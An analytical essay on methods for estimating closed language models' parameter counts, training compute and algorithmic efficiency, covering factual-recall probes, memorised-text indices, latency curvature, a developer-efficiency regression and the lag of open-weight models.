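A model can't work out the year a small town in Maine was founded, as it could the answer to an arithmetic problem, so it has to store the year during training, which takes up parameters. Experiments suggest that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If the town could have been founded in any of about 500 years, storing the right one takes about 9 bits, whatever the training method.

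In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) used this limit to estimate the size of closed models. Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. An easy question is to name the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest is to name the country that contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). Others are about the work of little-known computer scientists. Li assigned the tiers by testing six reference models of increasing size and placing each question in the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly. The last tier holds the questions that none of the six could answer.

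Larger models remember rarer facts, and across open-weight models the average score A rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the total parameter count N:

A = α log₁₀ N + β

Rearranging this gives a size estimate for a closed model:

N = 10^((A − β)/α)

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, the fit covered 89 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. A tenfold increase in size added about 15 percentage points to the score. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.2 to 29 trillion. Because the estimated size grows exponentially with the score, a five-point error in the score roughly doubles or halves the estimate.

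Two outside researchers reran the code and found errors in both the scoring and the questions. Each wrong answer was supposed to subtract a point, so a model that guessed badly could have a negative score on a hard tier. According to the paper, these scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often on questions they can't answer. Their higher scores flattened the fitted line, so GPT-5.5's lead over open-weight models translated into many more parameters.

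The researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including 86 of the 345 about computer scientists, mostly because several scientists had the same name. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 4 trillion to 1.1 trillion. The corrected 90 per cent interval was wider, at a factor of 5.7 either way. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, the original method gave 3.1 trillion and the corrected one 0.7 trillion. The researchers took the new figure for GPT-5.5 as evidence that the method was unreliable, and remained quite uncertain about the model's true size.

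Li accepted the criticism and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, with no outside review. Li then tried 12 combinations of scoring rules and reference models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 faulty questions. Its line, fitted to 93 open-weight models, explains 91 per cent of the variation in their scores. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of 2 of the actual size. Some errors were large. Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, was estimated at about 18 billion, and Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion.

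The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion parameters (90 per cent interval: 1.5 to 15.1 trillion), and the estimate for Claude Fable 5 is 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2 trillion). Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the fit has only two reference points above a trillion parameters. The table shows how the estimate for GPT-5.5 changes with the scoring rule in the revised paper.

| Score for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | Points gained per tenfold increase in size | Variation explained (R²) | GPT-5.5 |
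|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None occur | 15.9 | 0.91 | 4.7 trillion |
| −0.5 | Raised to zero | 16.6 | 0.94 | 4.6 trillion |
| −0.5 | Kept | 22.7 | 0.91 | 2.2 trillion |
| −1 | Raised to zero | 16.5 | 0.93 | 4.9 trillion |
| −1 | Kept | 29.5 | 0.83 | 1.5 trillion |

We can't tell from fit alone which rule is right for closed models. Penalties of 0 and −0.5 (with negative scores kept) explain open-weight models about equally well, but they give estimates for GPT-5.5 that differ by a factor of 2.

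Dropping the penalty also creates a problem, because a refusal then counts the same as not knowing the answer. In the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 15 per cent of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85 per cent. Their overall scores were 72.6 and 51.1 per cent, which the fitted line converts to about 1.1 trillion and 50 billion parameters. Anthropic may have changed the model's size, but a 22-fold reduction is hard to believe. Claude Opus also seems to shrink, from 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, and Li attributes this to more frequent refusals too. A harsh penalty for wrong answers reverses the order of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4.1, which rarely refuses. It raises the estimate for Opus from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion and lowers the one for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion.

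Estimates from recall and from serving speed also differ on how much OpenAI shrank its models in 2024. On the revised line, GPT-4's score of 68.6 per cent corresponds to about 620 billion parameters and GPT-4o's 65.4 per cent to about 390 billion. Both intervals are wide enough to include the sizes Erdil used. But the recall estimates make GPT-4 only 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o, while Erdil's sizes make it about eight times as large.

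Wrong answers can help show whether two products come from the same training run, because independently trained models rarely make the same mistake about an obscure fact. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both got a rare fact wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56 per cent of the time, which suggests that they share weights. Between successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the figure was always below 10 per cent, so OpenAI may have retrained the model or changed its base substantially each time. A compute estimate that treats GPT-5.1 as a fine-tuned GPT-5 could therefore miss a whole pre-training run. The evidence is thin, though, with only 11 to 48 shared errors for each pair of successive versions.

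### Recall per parameter since 2023

The paper's most useful result may be the one for open-weight models. Li modelled recall scores as a function of size and release date for 100 such models from September 2023 to June 2026. Among models of the same size, recall scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95 per cent interval of −0.04 to 0.33, so there was no clear improvement. But scores on the GPQA Diamond science questions rose by about 2 points a month at a given size. The researchers who criticised the paper's first version also found no clear improvement in recall in any variation they tried, including one that allowed for differences between developers.

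This makes recall a better gauge of size than ordinary benchmarks. If OpenAI uses better methods to train a new model the same size as its last one, benchmark scores will rise, but the score on obscure facts, and so the estimated size, should barely change. Outsiders can then see that the model improved without growing, although recall doesn't show whether the gain came from better methods or from training on more tokens.

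Some drift is still possible. A model of constant size would appear to grow 1.3-fold a year at the central estimate and 1.8-fold at the top of the interval. Over two years, the higher rate would compound to a factor of more than 3, as large as the error in a single size estimate.

The result also comes entirely from open-weight models. *Beyond Scaling* predicts how well models recall facts from the models' size and from how often and how specifically the training data mentions each fact. If Google trained Gemini on books or websites that other developers don't have, Gemini could recall more than an open-weight model of the same size, which would make it seem larger than it is. If a developer replaced much of its web text with computer code or synthetic exercises, its model could recall less and seem smaller. These errors would largely cancel when outsiders compared successive models from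 a developer that kept its data mix constant, but they can't check whether it did.

### Memorised texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses famous texts instead of obscure facts. Almost every developer trains on *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, so differences in what models remember of them should depend less on access to data. The method prompts a model with fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 such texts and asks for the next word. It also uses four obscure, recent texts to measure how well the model predicts words it hasn't memorised.

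The result is a list of 444 accuracy figures for each model. Nikolić combines them into a single index z, the weighted combination that best separates the models, and fits it to 19 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token:

parameters in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

The curve explains 95 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of size, and it estimated the size of every dense model to within a factor of 2 when that model was left out of the fit. The size of mixture-of-experts models is harder to estimate, because each token uses only some of their parameters. For these, Nikolić gives only a lower bound, which is the higher of half the curve's estimate and the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats.

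All 16 open mixture-of-experts models were larger than their lower bounds, but the bounds ranged from 11 to 86 per cent of the true size. For closed models, the lower bounds are 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4's bound is also between 11 and 86 per cent of its true size, the model has between about 130 billion and a trillion parameters.

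GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a bound of 111 billion parameters because that is the size of Command A, the largest dense reference model they clearly beat. Four open models with between 397 billion and a trillion parameters have the same bound, so OpenAI's models could differ in size by at least as much. Nikolić therefore reads too much into the shared bound in taking it as a sign that OpenAI stopped increasing the size of its models. The largest dense reference models have 405 billion parameters, which also limits how high that comparison can place Claude.

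The method can also fail if fine-tuning has eroded a model's memory of literature or if a developer has trained the model not to reproduce it. Nikolić doesn't test whether newer models remember these texts better than older models of the same size, so it is less clear than with Li's questions that algorithmic progress leaves the relationship between recall and size unchanged.

The table compares the methods on four closed models. Li's figure for GPT-4o is calculated from the model's score, and each method's own range is in brackets.

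| Model | Speed and price (Erdil) | Price alone (Premoli and colleagues) | Recall of facts (Li, revised) | Lower bound from texts (Nikolić) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 trillion | – | 0.39 trillion (0.12–1.2) | 0.11 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 11 trillion (3.5–38) | 1.1 trillion (0.33–3.4) | 0.11 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 17 trillion (5.1–54) | 0.77 trillion (0.24–2.5) | 0.41 trillion |
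| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 46 trillion (14–150) | 1.6 trillion (0.50–5.1) | 0.43 trillion |

The two memory-based methods give compatible estimates, though mainly because lower bounds and wide intervals rarely conflict. Estimates from price alone are about 10 to 30 times higher than those from factual recall, and the two ranges don't overlap for these models.

### Prompt length and attention

Response times can also provide evidence about a model's design. A model has to process the whole prompt before it starts to answer. In a standard transformer, full attention compares each token with every token before it. A prompt of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons in each attention layer, so doubling the prompt's length quadruples that work. Most of the other work is the same for every token, so it only doubles.

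In a 2026 study, Epoch AI measured how long closed models took to produce their first token after receiving prompts of roughly 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. It turned off reasoning, asked for a one-word answer and sent prompts of different lengths in random order, so that busy periods wouldn't affect one length more than another. It then fitted this curve:

T = α + βx + γx²

T is the delay in seconds and x is the prompt's length in millions of tokens. α is the fixed delay, β measures the work that grows in proportion to length, and γ measures the curvature that full attention should produce.

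| Model | β | γ | 95% interval for γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.5 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.5 | 11.6 | 8.6 to 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.1 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.4 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the squared term accounts for about 6 per cent of the delay at 100,000 tokens but 42 per cent at 850,000. Claude Sonnet 5's delay rises almost linearly throughout. Anthropic has therefore probably replaced much of the full attention in Sonnet 5 with something that needs less compute, as several open-weight developers have done. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, for example, use full attention in only a quarter of their attention layers, which cuts the squared term by a factor of four. Prices are consistent with this inference. OpenAI charges double for input when a GPT-5.6 prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, while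 Anthropic's price per token stays the same.

The result for Claude Opus 5 is inconclusive. Its central estimate of curvature is close to zero, but its response times were about five times as noisy as Sonnet's. The interval includes both zero and the central estimate for GPT-5.6 Terra, so Opus could have no curvature or as much as Terra.

Comparing GPT-6 Sol with its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, is more relevant to algorithmic progress because it shows how one developer's product changed between releases. The curvature fell by 59 per cent, from 11.70 to 4.77. GPT-6.1 Sol took a second longer than GPT-6 Sol on a 50,000-token prompt but was 2.3 seconds faster on an 850,000-token one.

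The published delays imply that β rose from about 9.6 to 11.7 seconds per million tokens while γ fell. Faster chips alone are unlikely to explain this, because they would have reduced both. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI reduced the amount of full attention in the model, although a change in how it splits long prompts across chips could have a similar effect.

Outsiders can't convert a 59 per cent fall in curvature into a yearly rate of algorithmic progress. More efficient attention saves a lot of compute on prompts of several hundred thousand tokens, but pre-training normally uses much shorter passages, for which attention is a small part of the compute. The saving could be larger in reinforcement learning on long tasks, depending on how long those tasks are and how much of its compute OpenAI devotes to them, but the company publishes neither figure.

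### From size to training compute

Even an exact count of total parameters would leave considerable uncertainty about training compute. Factual recall tracks total parameters more closely than active parameters, but the rule of six uses active parameters. Among open mixture-of-experts models, Li finds that total size explains 67 per cent of the variation in scores and active size only 41 per cent. The active share also varies widely between open models. Of those Nikolić tested, Qwen3-Next uses about 4 per cent of its parameters for each token and a version of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 about 16 per cent, so assuming a typical share could easily put the estimate off by a factor of 2.

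Response times don't solve this problem. Claude Opus 5's β of 20.4 means it processes about 49,000 prompt tokens a second, ignoring the fixed delay and any curvature. If Anthropic used eight chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40 per cent utilisation, Opus would have about 33 billion active parameters. With 32 such chips, it would have about 130 billion. Outsiders also don't know how many chips handle each request.

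They also don't know the number of training tokens. The table applies the rule of six to two illustrative sets of assumptions for a model like GPT-5.5. The total parameter counts are the estimate from Li's first version and the estimate after the replication corrected it. The other inputs are plausible guesses.

| | Low case | High case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.5 trillion | 9.7 trillion | 6.5 |
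| Active share | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Active parameters | 75 billion | 970 billion | 13 |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 50 trillion | 2.5 |
| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 32 |

The high case is about 32 times the low one, and neither includes reinforcement learning. By comparison, the estimates for GPT-4.5 based on chips and training time differ by a factor of about 8. Using the revised paper's interval for GPT-5.5 wouldn't help much, because its upper end is ten times its lower end and the estimate would still require guesses for the active share and the number of tokens.

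Comparing two models from the same developer should remove some of the error, because OpenAI may use a similar active share and similar data for both. The revised estimates make GPT-5.5 about 2.3 times as large as GPT-5. But if the errors in the two estimates were independent, the 90 per cent interval for that ratio would run from about 0.5 to 12. Shared errors would narrow the interval, but a difference in how often the two models refuse to answer could bias the ratio in either direction.

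Training compute can also grow while model size stays the same. Erdil gives the example of Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, up from 2 trillion for Llama 2 70B, so compute rose about 7.5-fold. If a closed developer did the same, even a perfect estimate of model size would show no growth, and anyone who inferred that compute had stayed constant would overstate the efficiency gain 7.5-fold.

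## Comparing developers' efficiency in one regression

With compute figures for enough models, a researcher can estimate each developer's efficiency instead of assuming all developers are equally efficient. Mertens and colleagues did this in a February 2026 study of whether leading developers have a "secret sauce". They used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

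### Data and equation

Most of the models come from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and ran the same tests on thousands of them. Mertens and colleagues collected training token counts by hand from developers' web pages and papers. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions, and adjusted the scores for random guessing.

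The sample has 770 leaderboard models with usable token counts but only 211 base models, because many of the 770 are fine-tuned versions of the same few. Each version counts as having its base model's compute but its own release date.

The regression is:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ c + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score as a fraction between 0 and 1, and c is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It is 0 for a score of 50 per cent and 1 for about 73 per cent, and it has no upper limit. The slope β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 30 per cent to about 49 per cent.

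The other terms shift the score at a given amount of compute:

- δ is the period effect, which all developers share. It compares models from October 2023 to June 2024, and from July 2024 to March 2025, with those from the first year.
- ν is the developer effect, which compares a company's models with those of a large group of smaller developers.
- ε is the model effect, which is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

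Multiplying compute by M raises the log-odds by β log₁₀ M. Any other effect is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

M = 10^(effect/β)

For the last period, δ is 0.692, so M is 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. Models from that period did as well as first-year models with 7.5 times their compute. DeepSeek's developer effect of 0.282 gives a factor of 2.3, and Microsoft's 1.407 gives about 60.

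The table converts all ten developer effects this way. Each range covers the estimated effect plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, converted with the slope fixed at 0.789.

| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Efficiency compared with small developers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 62× | 41–92× |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 61× | 37–99× |
| 01.AI | 1.071 (0.159) | 23× | 9–56× |
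| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13× | 0.2–950× |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10× | 0.2–550× |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 9× | 0.2–380× |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7× | 2–22× |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6× | 2–19× |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 5× | 1–23× |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3× | 0.6–8× |

Nvidia and Microsoft probably owe part of their lead to compute that the study doesn't count. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, one of the study's examples of an efficient model, by pruning a 15-billion-parameter model that it had already trained on 8 trillion tokens. It then retrained the pruned model on 94 billion tokens. The study's figure of 10^21.4 FLOP matches the retraining alone, while the original model took nearly 300 times as much compute. Microsoft's Phi models, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites as an example of efficient training on synthetic data, may also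 have relied on a teacher model whose compute wasn't counted.

Still, large differences between developers are plausible. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, made a more direct comparison in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It trained a series of models with about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP and measured how well they predicted text kept out of training. To match the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Magic's method needed 48 times less compute on private code, 45 times less on research papers and 127 times less on mathematics problems. To match Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it needed 47, 35 and 15 times less, respectively. Magic couldn't make the same comparison with Claude, Gemini or GPT, because their developers don't release the base models.

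### How much of the improvement comes from compute

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from their own research group, gives the same figure for the share that "scale alone" explains. Across the whole sample, developer effects account for 14 to 18 per cent of the differences in scores. Compute, period and developer together explain only 53 per cent of the variation, so nearly half is among models with the same predicted score.

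Mertens and colleagues find that one company can train two models whose compute efficiency differs more than 40-fold. They see this as a sign of experimentation, specialisation and the unpredictability of training. Errors in the compute figures would also create differences in measured efficiency, as would training one model more heavily on exam-style questions.

To separate the sources of progress, the researchers compared two pairs of models and split the change in log-odds within each pair into the regression's four parts. The first pair shows the rise in the highest score, from 30.2 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6 per cent for GPT-4.5. The second shows the change in the smallest model to score at least 15 per cent, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B, which took about a fiftieth of Flan-UL2's compute.

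| Source of the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Among small models, shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to the fall in the compute needed to reach a given score. The fall was greatest for modest scores, at up to a factor of 8,000 over the sample period. These are catch-up gains, and leaving out the compute used to train a teacher or parent model can inflate them.

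For the top models, compute contributes more than the entire improvement, and the model effect subtracts 1.3. By the conversion above, GPT-4.5 would have to be about 44 times less efficient than the regression predicts, relative to Llama 2 70B. An error in the compute figure for GPT-4.5 would produce the same model effect.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

For 16 closed models, Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of parameters and training tokens. Even if those estimates were exact, the regression would measure the developers' efficiency very imprecisely. OpenAI's efficiency ranges from 0.2 to 550 times that of a typical small developer, so it could need five times as much compute or only 1/550 as much. Anthropic's and xAI's ranges are about as wide.

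The ranking of the three companies isn't informative either. xAI has the highest estimate, even though Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

The ranges are so wide because these models used far more compute than most of the sample. The regression estimates the score expected from OpenAI's models given their compute by extending a line fitted mostly to much smaller models, so a slightly different slope gives a very different developer effect. The narrower ranges for Nvidia and Microsoft probably understate the uncertainty, because the regression groups its errors by developer, which leaves out most of the uncertainty from differences among a developer's own models.

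Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on smaller samples, which gives an idea of how much the slope matters. The table converts those results into each closed developer's efficiency relative to Meta.

| Sample | Models | Slope | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.789 | 2.2× | 1.8× | 2.8× |
| Major developers only | 122 | 0.885 | 1.8× | 1.6× | 1.8× |
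| Major developers, above-median compute | 61 | 0.467 | 31× | 18× | 52× |

The last row has the advantage of comparing closed models with others closer to their own scale. But that half of the sample includes all the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models, so their uncertain compute figures affect this row the most. Random errors in compute flatten the fitted slope, which enlarges every efficiency factor. The regression therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI's efficiency lead over Meta is close to a factor of 2 or well above 10.

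Theory doesn't settle the slope either. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, July 2026), from the same MIT group, derives a link between compute and test errors from DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law. It treats an answer as a run of tokens that must all be right and assumes that the errors are independent. Under these simplifying assumptions, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Near the top of the scale, the full regression implies a factor of less than 8, and the regression for high-compute models implies about 30. If the theoretical figure is closer to the truth, the regression attributes to compute some gains that came from better methods.

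### Effects of overstated compute

If the study records a closed model's compute as h times its true value, the equation attributes an extra β log₁₀ h to compute. When the error is the same for all of a company's models, the developer effect falls by that amount, and the estimated efficiency is the true efficiency divided by h. For example, if OpenAI's compute were overstated tenfold, its efficiency factor should be about 100 instead of 10, and 0.789 of the log-odds that the study attributes to scale would be due to OpenAI's methods. If only one model's compute is wrong, most of the error goes into its model effect instead.

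There are good reasons to suspect overstatement. The estimates come from LifeArchitect.ai, a website run by Alan D. Thompson (not the study's co-author, Neil Thompson). His guesses about model size can be good. He put Grok 3 at about 3 trillion parameters, and xAI's chief executive gave the same figure in November 2025. The site's *Models Table* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1 trillion, fairly close to Li's estimate of 0.77 trillion from a test of factual recall. But its figure of 3 trillion for GPT-5.4 is almost three times Li's estimate.

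However, Thompson's estimate for Grok 3 is of total parameters, which overstates the compute of any mixture-of-experts model. He also bases his estimates partly on benchmark results, so they are circular in the same way as Epoch AI's benchmark-based figures. As a result, the regression will count some of an efficient model's efficiency as scale.

The hardware that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used for GPT-4.5 implies 9 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well below the study's figure of about 4 × 10²⁷. If the slope stays the same, compute then contributes 1.6 to 2.3 points of the 2.5-point rise since Llama 2 70B, or roughly 65 to 90 per cent. At the lower end, the four parts add up to the full rise with almost no model effect, so GPT-4.5 would be about as efficient as is normal for an OpenAI model, rather than exceptionally inefficient.

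Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates for closed models. The top model was then DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2 per cent. Compute contributed 1.5 to the rise since Llama 2 70B, shared progress 0.7 and the developer effect −0.3. The compute figure implies that the slope stayed close to 0.79, so the outside estimates did not produce it.

But the rerun also has an error. It gives DeepSeek-V3's compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the rule of six applied to all 671 billion of the model's parameters. Counting only the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times lower. With that figure and the same slope, compute contributes about 0.5. The two scores imply a total rise of 1.8, so compute's share falls from about 80 per cent to a little over a quarter. (The published total for this comparison is 2.5, which matches neither the scores nor the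 sum of the published parts.) Correcting the compute of every mixture-of-experts model would also change the slope, so the new share is approximate.

The same correction would make DeepSeek look much more efficient. Its factor of 2.3 is the lowest in the table, which is hard to reconcile with its reputation, but some of its models in the sample are probably mixtures of experts like V3. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models use all their parameters for every token, so the rule of six gives the right figure for them. The comparison therefore unfairly favors Meta over developers of mixture-of-experts models.

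Leaving out the closed models tests whether they distort the general relationship between compute and scores. It can't show how efficient OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI are, because it removes all their models with estimated compute. It also doesn't support the claim that scale explains 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance, because the leading open-weight model's compute figure is wrong too.

### Efficiency levels and rates of improvement

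Even perfectly estimated developer effects wouldn't show whose methods are improving fastest, because the regression gives each company one value of ν for the whole sample. Suppose OpenAI was 5 times as efficient as Meta in early 2023 and 20 times as efficient two years later. Its estimated lead would be about 10 times, the same as if the lead had been a constant 10 times throughout. The differences from that average would go into the model effects, which would be negative for OpenAI's early models and positive for its later ones.

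To measure separate rates, researchers would have to estimate a developer effect for each period. Mertens and colleagues considered a similar test but decided they had too few observations. Sixteen closed models from at least three companies over three periods would average fewer than two models per company in each period.

Shared progress is the only rate the regression estimates. The middle of the first period is about 20 months before the middle of the last, so a gain of 7.5 times works out to about 3.5 times a year. That is close to several other published estimates, but the progress wasn't steady. The period effect was already 0.702 in the middle period, so the regression finds a nearly eightfold gain in less than a year and then none. One possible reason is that people kept uploading new versions of old base models, which would make later periods look less advanced than they were.

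The rate also changes with the sample. Among the 122 models from major developers, shared progress was 2.2 times over the period, or 1.6 times a year. Among the 61 with above-median compute, it was 51 times, or about 11 times a year, with a 95 per cent range of 2.3 to 57. Most of the difference comes from the flatter slope in the smaller sample. With the full sample's slope of 0.789, the same period effect would give only about 4 times a year. The difference is therefore not good evidence that methods improve much faster at the frontier.

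Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed over time, as it would if newer methods saved more compute in larger runs. The slope was 0.642 in the first period, 0.770 in the second and 0.802 in the third. The differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that there is no evidence of a meaningful shift. But the test isn't sensitive enough to rule one out. If the slope did rise from 0.642 to 0.802, the compute saved by newer methods would grow by a factor of about 1.8 with each tenfold increase in scale, and by a factor of almost six over three orders of magnitude.

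Other robustness checks were more reassuring, but on narrower points. The estimated developer effects stayed similar when the researchers measured time by quarter or with a smooth trend, and other versions of the log-odds curve made little difference. The researchers also repeated the analysis on 785 models with scores on a mathematics test. None of these checks corrects the compute figures or allows a developer's lead to change.

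Whether developers improve at different rates matters for forecasts. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer whose spending on compute grows every year with one whose spending stays constant. They assume that both benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms:

frontier effective compute = (gᵢ gₐ gₕ)ᵗ C₀

fixed-budget effective compute = (gₐ gₕ)ᵗ C₀

Here gᵢ is the yearly growth in the frontier developer's investment, gₐ is algorithmic progress, gₕ is hardware progress, t is time in years and C₀ is the compute both developers start with. The ratio of the frontier developer's effective compute to the other developer's grows by gᵢ a year. If the frontier developer's algorithms improved 4-fold a year and the other developer's 3-fold, the ratio would grow by an extra third every year. Fogelson and colleagues cite the secret-sauce study as a reason to think some proprietary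 gains may not spread.

Their paper also shows why test scores can hide such a gap. A score can't exceed 100 per cent, so the difference between the two developers' scores eventually disappears even as the ratio of their effective compute keeps growing. With a slope of 0.789, a tenfold advantage in effective compute raises a score of 50 per cent to 69, but a score of 95 per cent only to 98. Log-odds avoid this problem, although near 100 per cent they depend on a few difficult or faulty questions.

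### Reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use when answering. When they included them, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Compute, period and developer each explained the same share of the variation across the whole sample as before.

Ten reasoning models make little difference among 809 models, but they represented a major change in method. Epoch AI has found that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer. Leaving them out removes one of the clearest recent cases of a closed developer finding a better method first. It also makes frontier progress look more dependent on pre-training compute than it was by early 2025.

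The sample ends a month after the release of GPT-4.5, just before that dependence weakened further. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute. With 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, the regression would predict that the MMLU-Pro score drops from about 85 to 78 per cent, other things being equal.

Mertens and colleagues warn that frontier progress may slow considerably if developers can't keep increasing compute as fast as before. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who compares developers' resources instead of running a regression, agrees that compute matters most for competing at the frontier. But if some of the gains that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute came from OpenAI's methods or from reasoning training, slower compute growth would reduce progress by less than their regression implies.

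## What the lag of open-weight models and falling prices imply

Outsiders can see when a closed model reached a score and when an open-weight model matched it, even if they don't know how either developer trained its model. If that delay stays constant, effective compute must be growing equally fast in both groups. Public prices also show how quickly a given level of performance gets cheaper to use. But to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from the delay, outsiders would need to know closed developers' training compute, and to estimate it from prices, they would need to know those developers' profit margins.

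### From a constant lag to equal growth

Suppose open-weight models reach every level of capability τ years after closed ones. If E is effective compute and G is the factor by which it grows each year among closed models, then

E_open(t) = E_closed(t − τ)

E_open(t + 1) ÷ E_open(t) = E_closed(t + 1 − τ) ÷ E_closed(t − τ) = G

The length of the lag does not affect the growth rate, so open models that stay two years behind improve as fast as those that stay two months behind. Each group's yearly efficiency gain is G divided by the growth in its training compute. If training compute grows at the same pace in both groups, efficiency does too.

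Now let the lag change by Δ years each year. Open models' effective compute then grows by a factor of G^(1−Δ) a year, and the two groups' efficiency gains compare as follows:

closed gain ÷ open gain = G^Δ × (open compute growth ÷ closed compute growth)

Ho and colleagues' capability scale implies that frontier effective compute grows by a factor of 26 a year (G = 26). At that rate, if the lag widens by one month a year and open and closed developers' compute grows at the same rate, closed developers' yearly efficiency gain is 31 per cent larger than open developers'. If the lag narrows by one month a year instead, closed developers' gain is 24 per cent smaller.

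The argument assumes that two models with the same score have the same effective compute, and that effective compute grows steadily. If the frontier speeds up, a constant lag in months means a growing gap in effective compute. The same scale implies that effective compute grew 8-fold a year before April 2024 and 60-fold a year after, so a four-month lag would be a factor of 2 in effective compute before that date and about 4 after it.

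### How long the lag is

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI, between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the earlier leader in at least 5 per cent of the resamples.

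That rule favors open models. If Epoch AI had required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. Six months also fits the 8-point gap better, since the frontier has been gaining about 14 points a year and would take nearly seven months to gain 8.

A more recent measurement of the lag is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which is designed to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

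Such single-day readings depend on timing, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, when the lag was 52 days. The earlier date is better for comparing methods, since a model's efficiency doesn't depend on when its developer uploads the weights.

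The choice of index also matters. On the score that Willison quotes, also from Artificial Analysis, Kimi was behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

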